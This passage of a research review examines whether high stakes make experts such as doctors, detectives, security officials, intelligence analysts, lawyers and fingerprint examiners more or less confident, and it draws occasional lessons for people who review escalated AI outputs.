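A more direct test would give doctors the same symptoms and change only how much harm a wrong diagnosis would do. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with family doctors that did part of this. Each patient scenario had two versions, one with a serious disease and one with a non-serious one, and the researchers assigned the versions at random. The doctors gave an initial diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. In their second scenario, they then saw a list of 12 suggested diagnoses before deciding what else to ask about the patient.

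Random assignment keeps more careful doctors from systematically getting sicker patients. But the serious and milder cases involve different diseases, and one may be easier to recognise than the other, so difficulty can still vary with severity. Johnson avoided this problem by showing both groups the same images, but he did not measure confidence. An experiment that combined his method with the family doctors' certainty ratings would come close to testing whether a frightening label changes professional confidence.

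Evidence from real patients also hints that doctors may underestimate a danger when it would be especially bad. *Availability, Wishful Thinking, and Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments for Patients with Suspected Bacteremia* (1991) examined physicians' estimates of the chance that a patient had bacteria in the bloodstream. Estimates tended to be lower when more was at stake for the patient, even after allowing for several clinical variables and how ill the patient was. The paper attributes this to wishful thinking.

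This is the opposite of what we would expect if the danger of missing an infection raised the doctor's estimate, as the value of an answer did for some of Locke and colleagues' participants. But a lower estimate could still make a judge more confident. A doctor who lowers her estimate from 20% to 10% becomes 90% sure that the patient is not infected, instead of 80%. Similarly, a reviewer who badly wants an output not to be a working recipe for a nerve agent might become surer that it is harmless. The study was observational, though, so patients with more at stake may have differed in ways that the researchers did not measure.

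### Detectives and ten confessions

Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, tested whether police investigators can recognise a false confession. They paid prison inmates to confess on tape to the crimes they were in prison for, and to make up confessions to crimes they had not committed. From these recordings, they chose five true and five false confessions, each from a different man.

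The judges were 57 investigators from Florida and Texas, with an average of 11 years' experience, and 61 psychology students. Some watched the confessions on video and others only listened to them. After each confession, they decided whether the man was guilty and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. In a second experiment, another 20 investigators and 21 students watched the same videos, but the researchers told them beforehand that half of the confessions were false.

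| | Students, first experiment | Investigators, first experiment | Students, told half were false | Investigators, told half were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 58.8% | 48.3% | 53.8% | 48.5% |
| True confessions believed | 62.9% | 63.8% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| False confessions believed | 46.1% | 67.1% | 45.7% | 53.0% |
| Average confidence | 6.21 | 7.35 | 5.74 | 7.03 |

In the first experiment, the investigators were less accurate than the students and more confident. Their main mistake was to believe false confessions. Believing confessions makes some sense in police work, because most real confessions are probably true. If 95% were true, an officer who believed every one would be right 95% of the time. But the habit hurt the investigators' accuracy in the experiment, because half of the confessions were false and nobody had told them so.

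The second experiment addressed this problem by telling the investigators that half of the confessions were false. They then believed about half of the confessions, but their accuracy was still no better than chance. Their confidence remained about 1.3 points higher than the students'. A wrong assumption about the base rate had therefore made them more willing to believe confessions, but it doesn't explain their high confidence.

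Kassin and colleagues suspect that police training is part of the problem, because it teaches officers to look for visual signs such as slouching and averted eyes, which do not reliably indicate lying. Their results fit this suspicion. In the first experiment, investigators who watched the videos were right 42% of the time, compared with 55% for those who only listened, but the watchers were more confident, with an average rating of 7.65 compared with 7.06. Investigators with more years of service also tended to be less accurate, though no more confident. Ten confessions are a small sample, as were Porter's twelve speakers, and a few convincing liars could have lowered everyone's score.

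Both groups heard the same ten men, so the difficulty of the cases cannot explain why the investigators were more confident. The stakes can't easily explain it either, since no one would be jailed or freed because of the questionnaire. The investigators may have carried their confidence over from their work. Catching liars is also presumably part of how many detectives see themselves, so the result fits Blanton and colleagues' theory of self-protection. But detectives differ from psychology students in age, training and much else, so this is only one possible explanation.

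The inmates may have had little to lose, and lies may be easier to spot when the liar is desperate. Kassin and colleagues cite mixed evidence on this. Police officers did no better than chance with televised pleas by people who had killed the relatives they claimed to be looking for, but in another study they could tell truths from lies in videotaped interviews where the stakes were high. In both studies the speaker had a lot to lose, so neither shows what happens when the person judging does.

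### Nearly 2,000 security officials

The largest of these studies, Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four defence colleges between 2015 and 2023. Each person estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 estimates. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most of the statements were about current facts, and a smaller number were forecasts.

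Statements that officials rated 90% likely were true 58% of the time. Some officials answered in words such as "almost certain", and excluding those answers lowers the figure to 57%. Among the numerical answers, statements rated 80% likely were true 55% of the time and those rated 95% likely were true 62% of the time, so accuracy rose only 7 points while stated confidence rose 15. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

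Friedman found that the officials could tell true statements from false ones to some extent, but that overconfidence cancelled most of the benefit. On the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who says 90% about statements that are true 57% of the time averages 0.35. Answering 57% would have given her 0.245, slightly better than the 0.25 she could get by answering 50% to everything. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. Friedman calculates that 96% would have improved their scores by being less certain in every answer.

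Officials who expressed more certainty also tended to have worse scores. This is partly because the scoring penalises extreme answers more when they are wrong, so the pattern doesn't show that the most certain officials knew least. But an organisation that picks reviewers for difficult cases because they sound sure could easily pick the wrong people.

The officials also tended to overestimate the probability of whichever statement they were shown. Friedman tested this with 280 pairs of opposite statements, showing each version to different people. For example, some judged how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 110%. An escalation form with the question "How likely is this output to be dangerous?"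 might therefore produce higher estimates of danger than one with the question "How likely is this output to be harmless?" If only escalated cases come with the first question, the effect of its wording could be mistaken for an effect of high stakes.

The choice of statements may have exaggerated the overconfidence, as it did in the informal question sets that Juslin and colleagues examined. But Friedman found similar results across a wide range of subjects, and officials were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time.

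Friedman's main reservation is that officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, so he treats their answers as a measure of their intuitions. The officials were badly overconfident even though no lives depended on their answers, so high stakes are not needed to produce overconfidence. Real consequences might increase it or restrain it. The Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident, and Friedman suggests that their organisation may have overcorrected for the usual bias.

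## Real judgments checked against outcomes

Intelligence analysts, lawyers and doctors, unlike the officials in Friedman's survey, make predictions as part of their work, and their mistakes can lead to bad policy, lost lawsuits and deaths. Researchers have checked how many of some of these predictions were right. The analysts, who were Canadian, were underconfident and the lawyers were overconfident, while the doctors' certainty was a poor indicator of when they had made their worst mistakes.

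### Fifteen intelligence analysts

The Canadian analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for their government's strategic intelligence unit. Mandel and Barnes collected the forecasts from reports the analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. In one report, an analyst judged it very unlikely that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months, and put the chance at 1 out of 10. The analysts gave each forecast a number like this in the internal version of a report but left the numbers out of the finished version. Two experts from outside the unit later worked out which of the predicted events had happened.

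The analysts were on the right side of even odds in 94% of the forecasts. They rarely hedged with a probability between 40% and 60%. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock's experts were also overconfident.

Mandel and Barnes in effect measure confidence in the more likely outcome, so a 10% forecast counts as 90% confidence that the event will not happen. By this measure, the analysts were right 94% of the time and underconfident by 7.6 percentage points, so their average confidence was about 86%.

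| Forecasts | Median underconfidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 4.4 points | 0.966 |
| Harder | 10.6 points | 0.913 |
| Less important for policy | 4.4 points | No detectable difference |
| More important for policy | 7.1 points | No detectable difference |

Discrimination here is the chance that an event that happened was given a higher probability than one that didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

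These analysts were more underconfident on important forecasts than on less important ones, the opposite of what we would expect if high stakes made them overconfident. They distinguished events that happened from those that didn't about equally well whether or not the question was important. Together, these results are the strongest evidence from real work against the claim that high stakes make people more confident in their judgments. Easy questions don't explain the underconfidence, because it was greatest on the hard ones, the reverse of the hard-easy effect.

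The effect of importance was small, though. The medians differ by less than three points, and difficulty and importance together explained about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence. When Mandel and Barnes fitted calibration curves to the forecasts, the curves differed by difficulty but not detectably by importance. The scores vary too little to reflect individual hits and misses, so Mandel and Barnes seem to have given each forecast the average gap for its probability level. If so, the result mainly means that analysts hedged more on important questions, for example by choosing 7.5 out of 10 instead of 9.

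Missing forecasts probably don't explain the good results. About 16% of the forecasts had no number because the analysts used words like "could" or "might", and about 20% of the rest were too vague to score clearly. Counting every forecast without a number as 50% raised the Brier score only from 0.074 to 0.097.

### Was it accountability?

Mandel and Barnes suggest the analysts were cautious because they were accountable. Tetlock's experts knew their forecasts would be anonymous, whereas the Canadian analysts had to defend theirs to their managers and then, with those managers, to senior officials who might not like them. Analysts know that a mistake on an important issue will harm them most, so accountability would explain why they hedged more on important questions.

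The data can't test this explanation because every analyst was accountable for every forecast, so there was no comparison group of forecasts that nobody had to defend. The experts' importance ratings are only a rough measure of accountability, since important questions may also have attracted more sources, more discussion and more editing.

Analysts may also be cautious by habit. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticises intelligence training for warning analysts about overconfidence while almost ignoring underconfidence. It cites evidence that analysts are underconfident even in experimental tasks, where presumably no government relies on their answers. If so, accountability for a particular forecast can't be the whole explanation. The article also raises the concern that combining accountability with warnings about overconfidence will make analysts hedge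 more without improving their judgment.

The scale could also account for some of the overall underconfidence, but it doesn't explain why analysts were more underconfident on important questions. They could choose only nine values, and the two highest were 9 and 10 out of 10. An analyst who was 96% sure had to claim either 90% or complete certainty, and most people would probably choose 90%.

### Forecasts written in words

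Mandel and Barnes later examined a larger set of 3,622 forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017). This time they translated words such as "likely" into numbers for the 2,013 forecasts where they could. The results were similar, with very good calibration and discrimination but some underconfidence.

The follow-up also tested whether the analysts had done well only because their topics were easy. Extreme forecasts, of 5% or less or 95% or more, should have been the easiest, but they were worse than the others at separating events that happened from those that didn't. Forecasts among the reports' key judgments, which analysts highlight for readers, were as good as the rest. Since key judgments are presumably among the most important, this also suggests that skill did not fall as the stakes rose. However, 44% of the forecasts were too imprecise to score.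 Even with all of these counted as 50%, the analysts did much better than various guessing strategies.

American intelligence reports did less well in a 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner, which compared them with a prediction market on a classified network where US analysts traded on what would happen. Because the reports expressed their forecasts in words, five analysts who had not written them read each report and estimated the probability it conveyed. Across 99 questions, the market had an average Brier score of 0.188. The estimates from the reports averaged 0.252, which is about what someone would get by answering 50% every time. On average, the events also happened less often than the estimates implied.

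In *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on the study, Mandel (2019) doubts that these scores measure the reports' accuracy at all. The five readers had to give their own forecast on each question just before reading the report, and these forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with their readings of the reports. Some correlation is natural, since both concern the same events, but the readers whose own forecasts were less accurate also produced less accurate readings, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five people. The average score for each person's readings ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the reports could look very good or very bad depending on who had read them.

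The American results may therefore show only how hard it is to recover a probability from prose, so they don't establish that the reports' writers were overconfident. If a reviewer writes that an output is "probably fine", anyone who later checks how often she was right will have the same problem.

### Lawyers predicting their own cases

Lawyers' forecasts also affect their clients, who may turn down a settlement because their lawyer expects to do better in court. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked American lawyers to choose a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer stated the minimum outcome they would consider a win and estimated their chance of achieving it. After the cases ended, the researchers compared the outcomes with these goals.

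The 481 lawyers estimated their chance of achieving their goal at 64% on average, and 57% achieved it or did better. The most confident lawyers were furthest off. Among civil lawyers who put their chances above 75%, the average estimate was 81% and the success rate was 63%.

The 65 most pessimistic lawyers gave themselves a 27% chance of success on average and succeeded 48% of the time, so Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues call them underconfident. By the measure Mandel and Barnes used, they were overconfident, because they were in effect 73% sure they would fail and failed only 52% of the time. Scoring all the lawyers this way raises their overconfidence from about 7 points to about 13, compared with nearly 8 points of underconfidence for the Canadian analysts.

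| Lawyers for | Average estimate | Achieved their goal | Later said they had achieved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiffs | 65.1% | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| Civil defendants | 65.1% | 62.6% | 70.3% |
| Prosecution | 72.8% | 67.1% | 77.2% |
| Criminal defendants | 50.1% | 43.7% | 60.1% |

Lawyers for civil plaintiffs, unlike most lawyers for civil defendants, often work for a share of the winnings. Yet the two groups gave the same average estimate of their chances of success, which suggests that a personal stake didn't raise confidence. The plaintiffs' lawyers were more overconfident only because they succeeded less often, which may reflect more ambitious goals or weaker cases.

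Among the criminal cases, the lawyers were less overconfident in those where the defendant usually had more to lose. In 90 cases of murder, rape, assault and other crimes against people, their average estimate of success was 63.6% and they succeeded 61.1% of the time. In 48 cases involving property or victimless crimes, their average estimate was 59.1% and they succeeded 47.9% of the time. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

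Choosing which cases to take can also produce overconfidence, even without wishful thinking. Suppose a firm accepts only cases that it thinks it has at least a 60% chance of winning. It will turn away many cases it has underrated and keep many it has overrated, so its estimates for the accepted cases will be too high on average. Spamann (2024) discusses this problem of lawyers choosing their side. Experiments can avoid it by assigning sides at random. Spamann notes that the bias, whatever its cause, will lead to mistaken predictions and poor strategy while the lawyer is working on the case.

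Only 481 of the 859 lawyers who made a prediction completed the follow-up, mostly because courts had postponed the other lawyers' trials. The postponed cases may have been more complicated, and the results don't show how well lawyers predicted the outcomes of those cases.

Researchers who run clinical trials are even more optimistic about their own work. According to *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, they gave their trials an average 60% chance of achieving the main scientific result (43% did), a 79% chance of recruiting enough patients (43% did) and a 72% chance of finishing on time (13% did). Investigators have more influence over a schedule than over whether a treatment works, so perhaps a sense of control made them more optimistic about finishing on time. People are also generally bad at predicting how long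 their projects will take.

### Doctors' certainty and the autopsy

Autopsies let researchers check diagnoses that doctors made when a patient's life was at stake. In *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?* (2001), Podbregar, Voga and Krivec reviewed the records of 126 patients who had died in intensive care and undergone an autopsy. They classified each diagnosis made before death by how certain it had been. The table combines their results with figures from their conference abstract, *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit* (2001).

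| Certainty before death | Diagnosis fully correct | Missed a diagnosis that would probably have changed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.3% | 8.7% |
| Minor doubt | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Major doubt | 34.2% | 10.5% |

Podbregar and colleagues concluded that doctors' certainty could not predict what an autopsy would find. That seems too strong for the middle column. They reported those differences as statistically insignificant, but a chi-squared test on the underlying counts shows that chance alone would produce differences this large only about 3% of the time. The last column fits their conclusion better, because doctors who were completely certain had made a potentially fatal mistake almost as often as doctors with serious doubts, but it is based on only 12 patients.

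The 60% figure is also less alarming because the researchers used a strict standard. They counted a diagnosis as fully correct only if the autopsy revealed no new active disease, including disease that would not have affected treatment. A doctor could correctly identify what was killing the patient and still not meet this standard.

In another comparison of clinical diagnoses with autopsies, Cameron and colleagues found that doctors' confidence tracked their accuracy fairly well. Overall, autopsies confirmed the main cause of death in 61% of cases. When doctors had called their main diagnosis "fairly certain", it was wrong about a quarter of the time. That isn't necessarily overconfidence, because "fairly certain" could mean anything from 70% to 95% sure.

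Doctors can also become more certain over the years without becoming more accurate. *Death certification* compared 742 autopsies from 1975 with 833 from 1984. Doctors in 1984 were significantly more certain about the underlying cause of death, almost entirely because they were surer about circulatory disease. They still made many errors in both directions, and they lost interest in having autopsies done as their certainty grew. All the patients had already died, so a change in the stakes is unlikely to explain the increased certainty.

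### Which deaths reach the autopsy table

All these figures depend on which patients had an autopsy. Of the 1,331 patients in Podbregar and colleagues' unit, 270 died, and fewer than half of those had an autopsy. The figures leave out patients who survived because a doctor made the right diagnosis. Among those who died, younger patients were more likely to have an autopsy, as were patients who had no chronic disease and whose diagnosis was in serious doubt.

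Doctors can look less accurate than they are if uncertain cases are more likely to be autopsied. Suppose doctors are certain about the cause of 800 of 1,000 deaths and correct in 90% of those cases, and uncertain about the other 200 and correct in half. Their true accuracy is 82%. If the hospital autopsies 80 of the certain cases and 100 of the uncertain ones, chosen at random within each group, the doctors will appear to be correct only 68% of the time. The accuracy measured within each group will still be right, at 90% and 50%.

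Choosing suspicious cases for autopsy within a confidence level distorts the estimate of accuracy more. Suppose the 80 autopsies among the certain cases include 40 of the 80 wrong diagnoses, perhaps because a relative or nurse had noticed something odd. Doctors who were right 90% of the time when they were certain would then appear to be right only half the time. Saracci warns in *Is necropsy a valid monitor of clinical diagnosis performance?* that non-random selection can severely distort estimates of accuracy.

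Selection seems to matter less in practice than in this example. Shojania, Burton and colleagues, in *Overestimation of clinical diagnostic performance caused by low necropsy rates*, compared three intensive care units. Autopsies revealed an important missed diagnosis in 39% of cases at a British unit that autopsied 8% of its dead, 32% at a French unit that autopsied 53%, and 26% at a Belgian unit that autopsied 93%. If doctors had been good at choosing the cases with missed diagnoses for autopsy, the Belgian figure should have been far lower than the British one. The units may have differed in other ways, but several other studies also found that doctors had little or no ability to predict which autopsies would reveal a surprise.

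Too few autopsies can also make doctors look more accurate than they are, because missed diagnoses in the other patients go undiscovered. In one American study, doctors had diagnosed 77 cases of a torn aorta before death, and autopsies revealed six more. Counting only those cases, doctors had caught 93%, but the hospital autopsied only about 14% of the patients who died. If it had missed cases at the same rate among the rest, the total missed would be 6 / 0.14, or about 43. Shojania and colleagues reduced this to 16 to allow for doctors choosing suspicious cases for autopsy. By that estimate, doctors had caught about 83%.

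An organisation that audits only the escalated cases that went wrong or drew a complaint will have the same problems, which a random sample avoids. *The Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure* (Shojania, Burton and McDonald, 2002) reports that one adviser pointed to a British recommendation to perform autopsies on all problematic deaths and a random 10% of deaths with no suspected problem. Other advisers saw practical obstacles to choosing cases at random, and surgeons on the panel believed that doctors requested autopsies mainly when they were unsure of the diagnosis.

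The autopsy studies show that doctors can be certain and wrong when a life depends on it. None of the studies compared serious cases with minor ones, so they don't show whether doctors would have been less certain with less at stake.

### Why analysts hedge and lawyers don't

High stakes gave both the analysts and the lawyers a reason to avoid mistakes, but the lawyers also wanted to win, whereas an analyst who predicts a coup gains little from the coup itself. This could explain why analysts were more cautious in more important judgments, while lawyers were too hopeful about their own cases. A reviewer may resemble the lawyer if her employer is eager to release a product, or if she has already told colleagues that an output is dangerous.

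Feedback is a less helpful explanation. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* describes weather forecasters as unusually well calibrated and links calibration to how often people learn whether their predictions came true. But the Canadian analysts forecast well without systematic feedback. Lawyers find out how their cases end, but they may not learn from the results. Among the 208 who missed their original goal, two thirds said they were pleased with the outcome, and many lawyers claimed to have met a goal they had missed. More experienced lawyers were no better calibrated than less experienced ones.

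Asking for numbers is not enough either. The lawyers gave numerical estimates and were overconfident, and the Canadian analysts were underconfident whether they used numbers or words. Numbers mainly make it easier to check afterwards how well someone judged.

Editing by colleagues is a more promising explanation. The lawyers and the overconfident security officials in Friedman's survey gave their own estimates, whereas the Canadian analysts' managers reviewed their forecasts. Drafting a report normally also involved extensive consultation with other experts and officials. Mandel and Barnes therefore regard the forecasts as the work of an organisation more than of any one person.

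Combining opinions can make forecasts both more accurate and underconfident. Suppose three colleagues start from even odds and each has independent evidence that favours a coup by 4 to 1, so each is 80% sure. If they average their forecasts, the result will be 80%, but their combined evidence favours a coup by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, which justifies more than 98%. If analysts consulted more widely on important questions, they would have been more underconfident on them even if nobody feared blame.

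An intelligence office could test these explanations by recording each analyst's probability before anyone else sees the draft, and again after the manager has reviewed it. If analysts are already more cautious on important questions before the review, editing can't be the cause. If the extra caution appears only after it, analysts working alone may be no more cautious on important questions than on others.

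## Inquiries into confident errors in major cases

Mandel and Barnes could count an intelligence office's correct forecasts as well as its mistakes, whereas an official inquiry usually starts from a single mistake that is already public. But investigators can interview the people who made the mistake and read their emails to trace how it got through several rounds of checking. Two American errors are unusually well documented: the FBI's matching of an innocent lawyer's fingerprint to a terrorist attack, and the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons.

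### A fingerprint from Madrid

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. The Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and asked other countries to help identify the fingerprints on the bag. The FBI wrongly matched one print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, who spent two weeks in jail. The print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The fullest account is *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Office of the Inspector General, the Justice Department's internal watchdog.

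Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, searched databases covering 47 million people. One search produced a list of 20 candidates, with Mayfield fourth. Green compared the prints, decided Mayfield was the source and, following the unit's usual practice, did not compare the remaining candidates. John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience, then verified the match, knowing a colleague had already made it.

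Michael Wieners, the unit's chief, agreed without doing a full examination. The upper left part of the print did not fit Mayfield's finger, and Wieners later said this area had given him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that it came from a separate touch. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither had time to study them properly. One said he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing.

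Green told a prosecutor that the match was a "100% identification". FBI examiners had to be completely certain before they declared any match, so the seriousness of the case could not have raised their stated confidence. This requirement also meant that nobody outside the laboratory could tell a difficult match from an easy one from the examiners' stated confidence.

On April 13, the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Green and Wieners re-examined the print and kept to their explanation. Two days later, an FBI counterterrorism supervisor wrote that the laboratory was "absolutely confident" and that its examiners would testify in any court. The laboratory had not yet found out why the Spanish disagreed or asked a new examiner to look at the print.

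Wieners flew to Madrid the following week to explain the match. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General heard conflicting accounts of the meeting. The FBI official who translated wrote the next day that all the Spanish staff "seemed satisfied". Two Spanish officials who were there said that nobody had endorsed the match and they had only agreed to look again. The FBI used the more favourable account in its application to arrest Mayfield on May 6. The judge understood it to mean that the Spanish police agreed with the FBI.

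By then, investigators had found nothing else linking Mayfield to the bombings and no record that he had travelled abroad. In the same application, the FBI suggested that he might have travelled under a false name because there was no record under his own. This resembles the distortion that Boyle and colleagues measured in entrepreneurs, except that the lack of records should have counted against the leading theory.

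The court then appointed an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, whom Mayfield's lawyers had picked from three names the FBI recommended. On May 19 he testified that the print was Mayfield's, though he called the identification "quite difficult". The FBI learned the same day that the Spanish police had matched the print to Daoud. The police had found Daoud's name on documents in the ruins of an apartment where several suspects had blown themselves up. His finger also matched the upper left part of the print.

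The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day. On the night of May 23, four FBI examiners with a combined 93 years of experience re-examined the print and declared it unsuitable for identifying anyone. Green said that nothing that night had convinced him he had made a mistake. The FBI withdrew the match on May 24 and formally identified Daoud in July.

### Did the pressure of a famous case matter?

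In June 2004, the FBI asked seven outside fingerprint experts what had gone wrong. *Report on the Erroneous Fingerprint Individualization in the Madrid Train Bombing Case* (Stacey, 2005) describes their review and the laboratory's response. The panel concluded that the pressure of a high-profile case and the power of the computer search had made Green expect a match. It also thought that knowing his conclusion had biased the examiners who later checked his work.

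Investigators from the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General were not convinced that pressure explained the error. Their *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* points out that the laboratory handles many famous cases without making such errors. Green had also searched for matches to at least seven other prints from the same Spanish investigation, under the same pressure, and had declared none. The investigators attribute their disagreement with the panel mainly to having had more time and material. The panel met for two days, while the investigators interviewed about 70 people and could compare both men's prints in detail.

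The seven other prints are good evidence that pressure alone did not make Green find matches indiscriminately. But none of those searches is known to have produced a print as confusingly similar as Mayfield's, so pressure could still have swayed Green's judgment of Mayfield's print.

The investigators put most of the blame on an extraordinary resemblance, with up to ten features of the print roughly matching both men's fingers in position and spacing. A large database makes such coincidences much more likely. Suppose one finger in 100 million resembles a particular print this closely by chance. An examiner comparing the print with a few suspects would almost never come across such a finger, but a search of 470 million fingers should find about five. One of the panel's experts had seen 25 to 30 mistaken identifications during 14 years on a certification board, and all but one had involved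 a computer search. He did not say what share of correct identifications had also come from computer searches, so his count doesn't show how much riskier they are. A filter that flags the most dangerous-looking AI outputs could cause the same problem by sending reviewers the harmless outputs that are easiest to mistake for dangerous ones.

Once Green and his colleagues had found the real similarities, they began to see others that weren't there. Five features they used to identify Mayfield matched nothing on Daoud's finger. None of the five was among the seven Green had marked before he saw Mayfield's prints. The examiners seem to have read details from Mayfield's finger back into blurred parts of the print from the bag.

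The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General identified one way the seriousness of a crime could cause a false match. Under the laboratory's rules, an examiner apparently could not answer "inconclusive" when both prints were clear enough to compare. If she could neither identify nor exclude a suspect, she would usually declare the print of "no value", and investigators would not learn about the possible suspect. The consulting examiners agreed that fear of missing a terrorist could push an examiner in that position into declaring a match. She would then be accepting weaker evidence but would still have to report the match as 100% certain, so the gap between her stated confidence and her accuracy would widen even if she privately felt no surer.

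Information about the suspect probably mattered more after the first match than before it. The examiners knew nothing about Mayfield's religion when they identified him. By the time the Spanish police objected, they had learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. Wieners admitted that if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising, the laboratory might have looked at the match more sceptically and caught the error. Mayfield's religion and his former client made him seem guiltier without making the consequences of a mistake more serious.

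### Fingerprint experiments

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used the Mayfield case to mislead experts. Their five fingerprint examiners had an average of 17 years' experience and had agreed to be tested at some point without knowing when. For each examiner, the researchers found a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match in a real investigation about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

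A colleague then showed each examiner the old pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid bombing. The examiners were told to ignore this and judge only the prints. Three now called their pair a definite non-match, one found too little information to decide, and one still called it a match.

The study had no comparison group of examiners who saw their old prints again without the story, so some of these reversals could be ordinary inconsistency. Inconsistency is unlikely to explain all of them, because even if examiners normally reversed a quarter of such decisions, the chance of four or more reversals among five examiners would be less than 2%. But five people are far too few to estimate how often context misleads examiners in general.

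The story also gave the examiners the supposedly correct answer, so the experiment tests the effect of a hint more than the effect of stakes. The examiners may have had a personal stake too, since they would not want to repeat a mistake that had embarrassed the FBI. They chose between a match, a non-match and insufficient information, and Dror and colleagues report no confidence ratings.

Earlier experiments by the same group came closer to testing the emotional side of a serious case. When prints were ambiguous, university students were more likely to see a match if the prints came with an emotional context than with a neutral one. The context made little difference when a pair clearly matched or clearly didn't. *Does Contextual Information Affect Expert Opinions* (2006), a summary from the US Justice Department, reports that subliminal messages had a similar effect on ambiguous prints.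 If examiners react like these students, pressure could be harmless in most famous cases and still contribute to an error like the one in Mayfield's, where the print was unclear and the resemblance unusually strong.

To test the effect of a crime's seriousness, Hall and Player (2008) randomly assigned 70 fingerprint experts from London's Metropolitan Police to examine a print from either a murder or a forgery, according to two sets of student notes, Coggle's *Hall & Player (2008)* and Coggle's *Hall & Player*. About half of those in the murder group who had read the crime report said it had affected their analysis, and far fewer said so in the forgery group. But the two groups' decisions did not differ significantly.

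This is the fairest of these tests of whether a serious crime changes an expert's verdict. It found no clear effect, but with about 35 experts in each group, it could have missed a fairly large one. The margin of error on the difference between the groups in how often they reached a particular decision could be as much as 23 percentage points. The result is also about what the experts decided, so it doesn't settle whether the murder made them more confident.

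### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a later official inquiry, reports that they judged Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence that it was likely to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. The United States invaded in March 2003, and inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme.

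The WMD Commission, appointed by the president, concluded in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The commission had interviewed hundreds of experts and reviewed thousands of documents.

The evidence for biological weapons was especially thin. In the late 1990s, analysts had said only that Iraq could have them. By 2002 they said it did, mainly because an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball had described mobile production units. He was the main source for these units, and he was lying. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, the commission called the agencies' reliance on him and their failure to scrutinise his claims the "primary reason" for their misjudgment.

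Curveball also affected the judgment on chemical weapons, although he claimed no inside knowledge of them. One analyst told the commission that his stories had "pushed" the chemical weapons experts to be bolder. Readers of the estimate would have seen two confident judgments that seemed to support each other. Two judgments that each have a 90% chance of being right will both be wrong only 1% of the time if they rest on separate evidence, but 10% of the time if they depend entirely on the same informant.

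The nuclear judgment relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew the most about enrichment, thought the tubes were probably for something else. The tubes turned out to be for ordinary rockets. As in the Mayfield case, informed people objected before the decision, but the main conclusion did not change.

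Some of the certainty seems to have come from editing. An article reposted by Artepolítica quotes a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that officials dropped several qualifiers and treated the conclusions as more definite as the draft moved up the chain of command. For example, analysts had written that Iraq had "probably" renovated a vaccine plant and had admitted that they could not determine some things about it. Managers also reviewed the Canadian analysts' drafts, but those forecasts were underconfident, so senior review can evidently accompany either overconfidence or underconfidence.

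The WMD Commission attributed the intelligence error on Iraq to poor information, serious mistakes in analysing it and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. It found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* reports that the commission thought American intelligence was not much better on other weapons programmes, such as those of North Korea and Iran. Secretive governments are hard to spy on, which may explain much of the error on Iraq. But the stakes were high in all these cases, so comparing them can't separate the effect of high stakes from the effect of scarce information.

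### Why several checks can fail together

Three FBI examiners and a court's expert all wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, and several intelligence agencies wrongly agreed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. For anyone who designs a review process, the most useful lesson of both cases is that many people can check a judgment carefully and still be confidently wrong.

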